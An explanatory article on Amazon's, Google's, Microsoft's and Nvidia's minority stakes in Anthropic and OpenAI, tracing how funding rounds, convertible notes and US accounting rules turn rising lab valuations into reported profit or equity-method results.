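# Big-tech minority stakes in frontier AI labs: valuation, reported gains and influence

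## The stakes, who holds them and how they were priced

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia own minority stakes (less than half of the shares) in frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The main labs are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Alphabet also owns part of the rocket company SpaceX, which has owned a third lab, xAI, since February 2026.

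These stakes have risen in value so fast that they now dominate some investors' results. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, up from $18.2 billion a year earlier. Its stores, advertising and cloud computing earned $27.5 billion of operating income. Another $53.4 billion before tax came from outside these businesses, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic". Amazon had not sold its shares. Nearly all of the gain, about $50.5 billion, came from raising the reported value of its Anthropic stock, according to the passages of Amazon's quarterly filing in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

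Operating income is what a company earns from its main business, and non-operating income is profit or loss from anywhere else. If a bakery makes $50,000 on bread in a year when its shares in a flour mill rise by $100,000, the $50,000 is operating income and the $100,000 is non-operating income, provided the accounting rules let the bakery book it. Amazon's operating and non-operating income are in roughly the same proportion.

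These stakes raise the questions of whether a rise in the price of unsold shares should count as profit and whether the investors have influence over the labs. A company that owns a seventh of an AI lab might expect some say in how the lab tests its models and when it releases them, and outsiders who worry about AI safety would like to know whether it gets one. Both answers depend on what the investors hold and how those holdings were priced.

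### What the investors buy

Shares in a private company have no daily market price. They are priced when the company holds a funding round, in which it sells new shares at a price agreed with investors. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which is the price per share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The investors in that round bought about 6.7% of Anthropic, and the valuation applies the price they paid to the other 93% as well.

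Investors in such rounds usually receive preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold. If an investor pays $100 million for preferred stock and the company later sells for $120 million, the investor gets its $100 million back and the ordinary shareholders divide the remaining $20 million. Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock in April 2026 and another $5 billion in the May round.

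Amazon made its earlier investments through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when stated events occur. The conversion terms can matter far more than the size of the loan. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) works through the terms in Anthropic's final prospectus for its public listing. Just before the listing, Amazon held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, which convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. At the listing price of $83, that claim was worth $152.8 billion, whereas an ordinary loan would have returned the $6.2 billion plus some interest.

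The last term is the non-voting share, which has a claim on profits but generally no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its listed-company version, Class N, the same rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy, except in voting and conversion. An owner of 1,000 Class N shares would receive the same dividend as an owner of 1,000 Class A shares, but could not vote for directors. If the owner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A, so the buyer gains a vote.

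### Who holds what

The Anthropic percentages below come from the final prospectus, as cited by Cape Fear Advisors and Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The amounts Amazon and Nvidia agreed to invest in OpenAI come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). An (e) marks an estimate, including any percentage calculated by dividing one published figure by another.

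| Investor | Company | Share owned | Cash invested | Type of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | About $18 billion (e) | Class N, plus convertible notes |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | About $33 billion (e) | Class N |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | 0.91% (e) from the November 2026 private sale, plus earlier purchases | $10 billion in that sale, plus earlier purchases | Class N in that sale |
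| Microsoft | Anthropic | 0.09% (e) from the November 2026 private sale, plus earlier purchases | $1 billion in that sale, plus earlier purchases | Class N in that sale |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Roughly 27% in October 2025, nearer a quarter since (e) | About $13 billion promised by October 2025 (e) | Shares in OpenAI's for-profit company |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 3.5% (e) | $30 billion | Shares from the March 2026 round |
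| Amazon | OpenAI | About 1.8% (e), or 5.9% (e) if it pays in full | $15 billion, with $35 billion more on conditions | Shares from the March 2026 round |
| Alphabet | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Under 10% (e) | Under $1 billion in 2015 (e) | Shares in a listed company |

The table's prospectus figures for Amazon and Google leave out 147 million shares that the underwriters, the banks running the sale, had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) confirmed on November 20 that they had used the option in full. Including those shares lowers Amazon's stake to about 14.5% and Google's to about 13.3%, calculated from the share counts.

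Amazon's 14.6% stake also excludes most of the shares promised under its notes. At the listing, Amazon received only 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares. The rest are held back by a 12% cap on its ownership, which Amazon chose not to waive. Since Amazon already owns more than 12% of the shares outstanding, the cap presumably uses a wider count of shares. Converting the notes in full would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%. Lichtenberg calculates that the unconverted part was worth about another $128 billion at the listing price.

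Before the listing, outsiders had to estimate the stakes. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported estimates in June that put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. Court documents put Google's at roughly 14%, which was close. The Amazon range was a little high for the shares Amazon now holds but far too low for everything it has a claim to, because the conversion terms were still secret.

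The total amounts Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic are uncertain. In November 2025 Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic (2026) counted "a portion" of that money in its February round. Cape Fear Advisors links Nvidia's $10 billion purchase in November 2026 to its commitment a year earlier, but says this is its own inference. Adding the purchase to the commitment could therefore count some money twice. However the money is counted, both stakes are much smaller than Amazon's and Google's.

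Microsoft said it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. OpenAI has since agreed to sell $122 billion of new shares. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank took $110 billion of that, which left too little for Microsoft to keep its percentage. Google and the fund manager Fidelity together paid $1 billion for just under 10% of SpaceX in 2015, and later share issues have diluted that holding. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a value of $1.765 trillion, so each percentage point was worth more than $17 billion.

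At $83 a share, Lichtenberg values Amazon's Anthropic shares at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. Together, the two companies had paid in about $51 billion. The difference of about $260 billion is a paper gain, meaning they have not turned it into cash by selling shares.

### How Anthropic's price rose

Anthropic's valuation went up at every step:

- March 2025: $61.5 billion, in a round for which Anthropic (2025) reported $3.5 billion of new money.
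- September 2025: $183 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion.
- February 2026: $380 billion, with $30 billion raised.
- May 2026: $965 billion, with $65 billion raised. Cloud companies supplied $15 billion of this under earlier commitments, including $5 billion from Amazon.
- November 2026: a listing on the Nasdaq exchange at $83 a share, which implies a total of $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion, depending on which shares one counts.

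From the first of these rounds to the fourth, Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold in under fifteen months. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was over $5 billion in September 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May. The valuation was up to 37 times run-rate revenue in September, 27 times in February and about 20 times in May, so investors paid less for each dollar of sales as the valuation rose. This counts against the idea that enthusiasm alone drove the increase, though run-rate revenue is the company's own figure and assumes that recent sales will last.

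In the listing, the public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. In a private sale alongside it, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares at the same price. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon did not take part. Google's $10 billion purchase was not a new commitment, because it reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from Google by the same amount.

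Most headlines put the listed company's value at $1.5 trillion, including that of Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale, worth about $1.10 trillion at $83 each, or $1.11 trillion with the underwriters' extra shares. The higher figure of $1.51 trillion also counts about 4.9 billion shares that do not exist yet, such as those promised to employees and those due under Amazon's remaining notes.

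The company's value at listing is 14% above the May round's $965 billion on the narrow share count ($1.10 trillion) and 56% above it on the wider count ($1.51 trillion). Private valuations usually include promised shares, so the wider count is probably the fairer comparison. The narrow count is the right one for calculating what percentage of today's shares an investor owns, and the prospectus uses it for Amazon's 14.6%.

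Trading began on November 19, and the shares closed the next day at $88.91. Investors in Anthropic now have a market price every trading day instead of waiting months for the next funding round.

### OpenAI, still private

OpenAI has no daily market price. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists its post-money valuations as $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. The March 2026 valuation is still the most recent from a completed round, but it relies partly on conditional funding, since $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

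In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing of its own, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. The company warned that "it may be a while", and it has since moved the date from 2026 to the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), in September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, and it now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had not completed that round by December 1, so $1.25 trillion is an asking price.

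### Why fund a competitor

Google and Amazon sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

The most obvious commercial reason for the investments is that labs buy enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run AI models. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon lists among its successes multi-year commitments to Trainium, its own AI chip, from Anthropic and OpenAI, "the two leading AI labs in the world". Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Nvidia's chips. When Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud.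 These commitments can be much larger than the investment. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years, about six times what Amazon has paid for its stake.

The cloud companies also resell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee, so a better Claude makes their clouds more attractive even where it takes sales from their own models. A stake is also a hedge. If businesses drop Nova for Claude, Amazon loses Nova sales but gains through its stake. Nvidia's position is simpler, since it earns most of its money from chips, and a lab with more cash can buy more of them. Lichtenberg finds a precedent for the non-voting stakes in Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, then a struggling rival.

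## How Amazon's stake in Anthropic becomes reported profit

Before the listing, Amazon held its stake in Anthropic as preferred stock and convertible notes. Under US accounting rules, a gain on the stock counts toward Amazon's profit only after someone pays a new price for similar shares, and a gain on the notes counts only after they convert into stock. These rules explain why Amazon's net income doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and then fell by two thirds in the third, while its operating income rose in both quarters.

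### The rule for shares

Until 2018, American companies rarely included a rise in the price of unsold shares in their profit. If the shares traded on an exchange, the owner usually updated their value every quarter but recorded the gain in other comprehensive income, which changes shareholders' equity but is reported separately from net income. If the shares were private, the owner generally kept them at cost, writing them down after a lasting loss of value but never writing them up.

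The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, changed this in January 2016 with Accounting Standards Update 2016-01. Listed companies had to apply it from 2018. Since then, they have generally reported changes in the value of shares they own in net income, whether or not they sell. The main exception is a stake that gives the investor significant influence. Investors normally account for such stakes using the equity method, as Microsoft does for its stake in OpenAI.

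Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter defines fair value as the price an owner would receive in an orderly sale between market participants on the reporting date. Listed shares have a market price every trading day, but someone has to estimate the price of a private share, and two careful people can reach very different estimates.

The Board therefore offered an option called the measurement alternative. A company that chooses it records its private shares at the price it paid and usually leaves that value unchanged. If the shares become worth less than their recorded value, the company writes them down. If someone buys or sells an identical or similar share of the same issuer in an orderly transaction, the company revalues its own shares at that price, whether higher or lower.

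Suppose an investor buys shares in a startup at $10 each. Over the next year the startup's sales triple, but nobody trades its shares, so the investor's accounts still show $10. Then the startup sells similar new shares at $30. The investor revalues its own shares at $30 and books a profit of $20 a share in that quarter, although most of the growth came earlier. If the startup next sells shares at $18, the investor books a loss of $12 a share.

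The investor has to judge whether newly issued shares are "similar" to its own, because each funding round usually creates a new series of preferred stock with its own terms. It has to compare voting rights, dividends, conversion rights and the order of repayment if the company is sold. If a difference affects value, the investor adjusts the new price before applying it to its own shares. It can't use the price from a forced sale, because that isn't an orderly transaction.

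Amazon's stake is easier to value than most because Amazon bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the May 2026 round, so it knew what a very similar share had just cost. It still classes its adjustments as "Level 3", the category for valuations that depend on a company's own assumptions. Level 1 would require a quoted price for an identical share.

### The rule for convertible notes

The 2016 change did not apply to debt, and a convertible note is legally a loan. Amazon classifies its Anthropic notes as "available-for-sale", a category for debt that the holder may sell before it falls due but does not actively trade. Amazon updates the notes' fair value every quarter, and the gains accumulate in shareholders' equity through other comprehensive income.

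Amazon invested $8.0 billion in these notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) places the whole investment in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the filing gives the longer period.

The notes have no market price, so Amazon estimates their value. It considers the rights attached to them, the prices of Anthropic's other securities, recent and expected share sales, the likely timing of a listing, and a discount because the notes are hard to sell. The reported value of the notes can therefore change in a quarter when Anthropic sells no shares, whereas that of the preferred stock normally cannot.

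When a note converts, Amazon gives up a loan and receives stock. It removes the note from its books, records the stock at fair value, and moves the note's accumulated gain into net income, which accountants call a reclassification.

Suppose a lender holds a $100 note that converts into 10 shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $50, the note is worth about $500, and the lender records the $400 gain in other comprehensive income. When the note converts, the lender reports the $400 as profit, although it is no richer because it has swapped a $500 note for $500 of stock. If the stock is private, the lender can then account for it under the measurement alternative.

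### The first quarter of 2026 in full

For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported net income of $30.3 billion, including $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's February funding round and the conversion of some of the notes into preferred stock had triggered the markup.

Amazon's quarterly filing shows that conversions moved $4.479 billion from other comprehensive income into profit, and upward adjustments on private shares added $12.328 billion. Amazon attributes both amounts, which total $16.807 billion, "primarily" to Anthropic.

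The balances in the filing let readers trace money between the two kinds of holding. In the table below, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others.

| Billions of dollars | Value of notes | Gain waiting in the notes | Value of preferred stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 14.8 |
| Notes converted into stock | −4.9* | −4.5 | +4.9* |
| New gains in the quarter | +1.3* | +1.3* | +12.3 |
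| March 31, 2026 | 42.2 | 36.3 | 32.0 |

What Amazon paid for the notes equals their value minus the gain not yet reported as profit. The cost of the notes it held fell from $6.3 billion in December to $5.9 billion in March, so notes that had cost about $0.4 billion converted to stock during the quarter. The conversion moved a $4.5 billion gain into profit, so the stock was worth $4.9 billion, about twelve times what Amazon had paid.

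Calculating from the preferred stock gives the same result. Its value rose by $17.2 billion, of which $12.3 billion was the upward adjustment, so the other $4.9 billion was newly converted stock. Amazon rounds its balances to the nearest $0.1 billion, so the $0.4 billion cost could be off by as much as half.

Amazon's statement of comprehensive income provides a further check. It shows that $3.337 billion, net of $1.142 billion in tax, moved out of other comprehensive income. Before tax, that is $4.479 billion, the same amount that entered profit. The statement also shows $1.17 billion of new pre-tax gains on all of Amazon's available-for-sale debt, compared with the $1.3 billion that the table implies for the Anthropic notes alone. Rounding and small losses on ordinary bonds can account for the difference.

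So $4.5 billion of the $16.8 billion had moved from one part of shareholders' equity to another. This transfer raised Amazon's profit and lowered its other comprehensive income by the same amount, without making the company more valuable. Amazon's comprehensive income, which is the sum of net income and other comprehensive income, was $26.9 billion, or $3.4 billion less than its net income.

The two methods also produced very different gains that quarter. Anthropic's valuation doubled between September 2025 and February 2026, and Amazon raised the value of its existing preferred stock by 83%, but the notes gained only about 3%. Amazon's December estimate for the notes probably already reflected the coming funding round, because its method includes expected share sales, while accounting rules kept the preferred stock at the September price. If so, one line of Amazon's December 31 balance sheet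 combined two very different valuations of Anthropic.

### Why the gains arrive in jumps

The preferred stock keeps its old value until a transaction sets a new one, so the timing of Amazon's gains depends on when Anthropic raises money. Amazon (2025) reported $9.5 billion of Anthropic gains for the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic raised money at a $183 billion valuation. Amazon (2026) highlighted three special charges but no Anthropic gain for the fourth quarter. Amazon (2026) also highlighted no Anthropic gain for the third quarter of 2026.

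| Quarter | Anthropic's funding round | Anthropic gain in Amazon's profit, before tax | Amazon's operating income | Amazon's net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $183 billion valuation | $9.5 billion | $17.4 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Q4 2025 | None | None highlighted | $25.0 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $380 billion valuation | $16.8 billion | $23.9 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $965 billion valuation | $50.5 billion adjustment | $27.5 billion | $62.6 billion |
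| Q3 2026 | None | None highlighted | $28.1 billion | $20.7 billion |

The timing of these jumps has little to do with when Anthropic grows, as the third quarter of 2026 shows. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in those three months, to $16.8 billion. No funding round took place, so Amazon had no new price at which to revalue its Anthropic preferred stock. Amazon's net income fell slightly from a year earlier, even though its operating income rose by more than 60%. Amazon attributed the fall mainly to the previous year's $9.5 billion gain.

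An outsider could have predicted Amazon's second-quarter gain closely. Amazon began the quarter with $32.0 billion of Anthropic preferred stock and bought another $5.0 billion in April, which AllMind identifies as the same series Anthropic had sold in February. That made $37.0 billion at the February price. The May valuation of $965 billion included $65 billion of new money, so the older shares were worth $900 billion at the new price, or 2.37 times February's $380 billion. Multiplying $37.0 billion by 2.37 gives about $87.6 billion, a gain of $50.6 billion, compared with the approximately $50.5 billion Amazon recorded.

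The same method is less accurate for the first quarter. It predicts a gain of $13.5 billion on the existing preferred stock, but Amazon recorded $12.3 billion. New shares issued to employees and others could explain the difference, because they raise a company's total valuation without raising the price of each share. The near-perfect match in the second quarter is therefore partly luck, but the calculation suggests that Amazon used about the same share price as the funding round, without a large discount for its lack of voting rights.

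The 2025 figures also fit the pattern. Amazon reported a gain of $3.3 billion in the first quarter of that year, when it first converted some notes. By December, $6.3 billion of its original $8.0 billion remained in notes, so about $1.7 billion had converted. That $1.7 billion cost plus the $3.3 billion released gain makes about $5.0 billion of preferred stock. Adding the $9.5 billion from the third quarter gives $14.5 billion, close to the $14.8 billion Amazon recorded at year-end.

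The gains on the notes attract much less attention because they are recorded in other comprehensive income rather than profit. In the second quarter of 2026, they may have been larger than the gain included in profit. If the notes rose to 2.37 times their previous value, as the preferred stock did, they went from $42.2 billion to about $100 billion, a gain of about $58 billion.

Amazon's balance sheet makes an estimate of that size plausible. "Other assets", the line that contains these investments, rose by $132 billion in the quarter. Thrift's *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* gives the new total as $284.1 billion. The adjustment to the preferred stock accounts for $50.5 billion of the rise, and cash spent on acquisitions and private investments for at most another $24.4 billion. That leaves about $57 billion, though the line also covers unrelated items such as video rights.

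Amazon's headline profit included a very large gain from its Anthropic stake but left out about half of the increase in the stake's value.

### Tax without payment, profit without cash

Investors generally owe US income tax on a gain when they sell the investment, but accounting rules require Amazon to record the expected tax in the same quarter as the gain. Amazon books this deferred tax as an expense and a matching liability, which it would pay after a sale.

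Amazon recorded $15.9 billion of net discrete tax expense in the first half of 2026, mainly because the value of its Anthropic stake increased, according to Thrift, which cites Amazon's filing. A company books a discrete tax expense in the quarter when the event behind it happens, instead of spreading it over the year through its estimated tax rate. The expense is about 25% of the half's $62.8 billion of upward adjustments, which is roughly the combined federal and state tax rate on such a gain.

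Converting a note into stock of the same company is generally not a taxable sale. When Amazon moved $4.5 billion of gains into profit in the first quarter, it also moved the related $1.1 billion of deferred tax, but it owed no tax on the conversion.

Amazon recorded $27.8 billion of income tax expense for the first two quarters of 2026 but paid $4.0 billion in cash. The Anthropic gains explain only part of the difference. Total deferred tax was $30.5 billion, nearly twice the discrete tax expense, and much of the remainder presumably comes from the large early deductions that companies can take for equipment such as data-center servers.

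The Anthropic markup adds nothing to Amazon's operating cash flow, because the cash flow statement starts with net income and removes everything that brought in no money. For the second quarter, Amazon started with net income of $62.6 billion, subtracted $53.4 billion of non-operating income and added back $17.7 billion of deferred tax, which left $26.9 billion. It then added $20.0 billion of depreciation and $6.0 billion of employee stock, and subtracted $7.6 billion for changes in items such as inventory and unpaid bills, to reach operating cash flow of $45.4 billion.

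Amazon spent $10 billion in cash on Anthropic preferred stock in the quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Over the year to June, its purchases of property and equipment exceeded its operating cash flow by $7.6 billion, and its long-term debt nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to $128.9 billion. Amazon borrowed this heavily despite a quarterly profit of $62.6 billion because most of that profit came from an increase in the value of shares it still owned.

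### Anthropic's loss on the same notes

Rising share prices had the opposite effect on Anthropic's accounts. The company lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. This is one of the largest losses any company has reported, but Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to non-cash adjustments on convertible instruments, which leaves $8.3 billion from everything else.

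If the 10 shares behind the $100 note from earlier rise to $50 each, the lender's claim is worth $500. A borrower that carries the note at fair value must then raise the liability from $100 to $500 and report a $400 loss. The borrower will settle by issuing 10 shares instead of paying cash, so the other shareholders bear the loss by owning a smaller part of the company.

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, pointing to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same half-year, and describes the notes as "already de facto converted". That description of the notes is fair in economic terms, because no sensible holder would ask for repayment of $6.2 billion when the notes convert into shares worth more than twenty times as much. But cash flow can overstate profit, since it may include customers' advance payments and leave out stock-based pay, and Anthropic's accounts show a loss even without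 the note adjustments.

Amazon put $67.3 billion of Anthropic gains into profit in the first half, and Anthropic lost $72.4 billion on its convertible instruments. The similarity between the two figures is mostly a coincidence. Nearly all of Amazon's reported gain came from preferred stock, and a company generally records no loss when its own stock becomes more valuable. Amazon's gains on the convertible notes it held went mostly into other comprehensive income rather than profit. Adding the two companies' net incomes together would therefore not cancel out the effect of Anthropic's rising price.

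### What the listing changes

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon's preferred stock became Class N stock. The 12% ownership cap limited Amazon to about 16% of the shares due under its notes, so only the gains on that 16% should now move into profit.

The accounting for the Class N shares depends mainly on whether they have a quoted price. Amazon can use the measurement alternative only for shares without a "readily determinable fair value", which normally means a current price on a registered exchange. If Class N has such a price, Amazon must update the shares' value every quarter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes only Class A as due to trade on Nasdaq, so on a literal reading Class N has no quoted price and Amazon could stay with the measurement alternative.

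But Class N shares generally convert on sale, so anyone who bought Amazon's shares on the market would receive listed shares. One can therefore reasonably argue that the Nasdaq price is very close to what Amazon could get for each share. Amazon and its auditors will have to choose between these readings.

Their choice may make little difference to the first figure. The private sale that Anthropic closed alongside its public offering provides an observable price for an identical share. The measurement alternative would therefore also require Amazon to raise the value of its former preferred stock to about $83 a share. Every later trade in Class A provides a price for a very similar share. To keep the value at $83, Amazon would have to argue that Class A is not similar enough, which would be hard because the two classes differ only in voting and conversion.

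Many investors also cannot sell straight after a listing because they have signed lock-up agreements, which typically bar sales for several months to keep heavy selling from pushing the price down. Some companies used to value locked shares at a discount, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board ended this practice with Accounting Standards Update 2022-03, in force for listed companies since 2024. Under this rule, a contractual ban on selling is a restriction on the owner, not a feature of the share, so the owner must ignore it when measuring fair value. The owner must also disclose how much of its holding is restricted and for how long.

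US rules also forbid a discount for the size of a holding. Amazon owns about 1.9 billion Anthropic shares, more than Anthropic sold in its public offering. Selling them quickly would almost certainly lower the price, but Amazon must still value each share in its accounts as if it were sold on its own.

The unconverted notes are harder to classify. If they are accounted for as available-for-sale debt, their gains would keep going to other comprehensive income until conversion. However, once the holder of a convertible note could readily turn the shares into cash, the rules can require it to treat the conversion right as a separate derivative, with gains and losses in net income. Private Anthropic shares could not easily be sold. Now that the shares trade, Amazon may have to separate the conversion right, unless a lock-up or the ownership cap keeps the shares from counting as readily sellable.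 If Amazon does have to separate it, later changes in the value of the remaining notes will affect profit before conversion.

### What the fourth-quarter report should show

Amazon has not published its results for the fourth quarter of 2026, which ends on December 31. It published last year's fourth-quarter results on February 5. The share counts, earlier balances and listing price of $83 are enough for an estimate. Every figure in this table is approximate.

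| Part of the stake | Shares | Value or cost before the gain | Value at $83 | Pre-tax gain entering profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former preferred stock | 1.65 billion | $92.5 billion recorded value | $137 billion | $44 billion |
| Notes converted at the listing | 0.29 billion | $1 billion cost | $24 billion | $23 billion |
| Notes not yet converted | 1.55 billion | $5 billion cost | $128 billion | None until conversion, if they stay available-for-sale |

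The $92.5 billion is the $32.0 billion of preferred stock Amazon held in March, plus $10.0 billion of purchases and the $50.5 billion adjustment, assuming Amazon made no significant change in the third quarter.

The total is about $67 billion before tax, well above the second quarter's $50.5 billion. Some of the $23 billion from the converted notes will be gains that Amazon already recorded in other comprehensive income, as happened in the first quarter. Roughly $123 billion of gains on the other notes should still be outside net income.

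Amazon will probably use the closing price on the last trading day of December, not $83. Each dollar above or below $83 changes the estimate by about $1.9 billion, so the $88.91 close on November 20 would raise it to about $79 billion. Amazon would have to write down its former preferred stock only if Anthropic's shares ended the year below about $56, the stock's recorded value per share.

From 2027 on, Amazon should report a gain or loss on the stake every quarter, instead of occasional large gains. A 10% fall from $83 would take about $16 billion off Amazon's pre-tax profit, more than half of its operating income in the third quarter of 2026. Its stake in the electric-truck maker Rivian, which listed in 2021, has had a similar but smaller effect. Thrift notes that losses on Rivian's shares contributed to Amazon's $2.7 billion net loss in 2022, a year when its main business made a profit.

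## How Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI, and what the method says about influence

Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $213 billion at the price of OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. Over the three years to June 2026, the stake added only about $0.2 billion in total to Microsoft's net income. Microsoft accounts for the stake using the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence over a company books its share of that company's profit or loss. Amazon's profit, by contrast, rises when investors pay more for Anthropic's shares.

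### Losses, and gains from dilution

Suppose a lab has 100 shares and its accounts show net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $20 billion. An investor holds 27 of the shares and records them at 27% of the net assets, or $5.4 billion. The lab then loses $10 billion in a year. The investor books 27% of that loss, or $2.7 billion, and lowers the recorded value of its stake from $5.4 billion to $2.7 billion. It would book the same loss even if the lab's share price had tripled that year, because the method uses the lab's accounts rather than the market value of its shares.

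The lab now needs money, so it sells 8 new shares to other investors at $1 billion each.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's shares | 27 of 100 | 27 of 108 |
| Investor's percentage | 27% | 25% |
| Lab's net assets | $10 billion | $18 billion |
| Investor's share of net assets | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion |

The investor owns a smaller percentage of a lab with much more money. It gave up 2% of the old net assets, worth $0.2 billion, and gained a 25% claim on the new $8 billion, worth $2.0 billion. US accounting rules treat this as if the investor had sold part of its stake, so it books the $1.8 billion difference as a dilution gain, even though it receives no cash.

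An equity-method investor can report this gain even if the share price has fallen since the previous round. The new shares only have to sell for more than the lab's net assets per share, which were $0.1 billion in this example. If the previous round had been at $1.5 billion a share, an investor that accounts for its shares as Amazon did would have to write them down after the sale at $1 billion, while the equity-method investor would still report its $1.8 billion gain. Frontier labs sell shares at many times their net assets per share, so almost any funding round gives an equity-method investor a dilution gain.

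### Microsoft's variant of the method

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, the year that ended on June 30, Microsoft explains that it uses this method, rather than taking 25% of OpenAI's result, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage. For each period, it works out what it would receive if OpenAI closed and paid out its net assets at the values in OpenAI's accounts. The change in that amount, adjusted for any money Microsoft has put in or taken out, is its profit or loss on the stake.

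Suppose an investor owns 25% of a lab with $8 billion of net assets and can take back its $3 billion investment before anyone else is repaid. In a liquidation, it would choose the $3 billion over its 25% share, which is worth $2 billion. If the lab loses $4 billion, the investor could still collect $3 billion from the remaining $4 billion, so it books no loss. If the lab then loses another $2 billion, only $2 billion is left to collect. The investor books a $1 billion loss, which is half of the lab's latest loss even though it owns a quarter of the lab.

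Outsiders therefore can't reliably work out OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* gives a figure for the quarter to September 2025 that matches Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI divided by 27%. But the $3.1 billion is after Microsoft's own tax. At the 24% rate that applied to Microsoft's OpenAI results for the full year, the pre-tax loss was about $4.1 billion, and dividing that by 27% gives about $15 billion. Neither estimate is reliable, because Microsoft's share of a loss need not match its percentage stake.

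### Microsoft's results from OpenAI

Before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the stake consistently reduced Microsoft's profit. The after-tax loss was $523 million in the quarter to September 2024, $939 million in the quarter to December and $583 million in the quarter to March 2025. It rose to $1.6 billion in the quarter to June and almost doubled in the quarter to September.

The table shows the five quarters since then, in billions of dollars after tax. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others.

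| Quarter ending | Effect of OpenAI on net income | Net income as reported | Net income without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | −3.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 |
| December 2025 | +7.6 | 38.5 | 30.9 |
| March 2026 | About 0* | 31.8 | About 31.8* |
| June 2026 | +0.5 | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| September 2026 | +0.2 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

In the restructuring, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft's percentage stake fell, and it booked a large dilution gain. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) says the deal let Microsoft book a gain while freeing OpenAI to raise more from other investors. It also argues that Microsoft's smaller stake is now worth more, which may be true at market prices. However, the gain Microsoft booked is the increase in its claim on OpenAI's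 net assets, which is a far smaller amount.

When OpenAI restructured, Microsoft's stake had little recorded value left. All of Microsoft's equity-method holdings, including OpenAI, were recorded at $6.0 billion in June 2025, and the next quarter's OpenAI loss reduced that by about $4.1 billion. An investor normally stops booking losses once the recorded value of its stake reaches zero, except on money it has promised but not yet paid. Another loss of that size would probably have reduced the recorded value of Microsoft's stake to zero.

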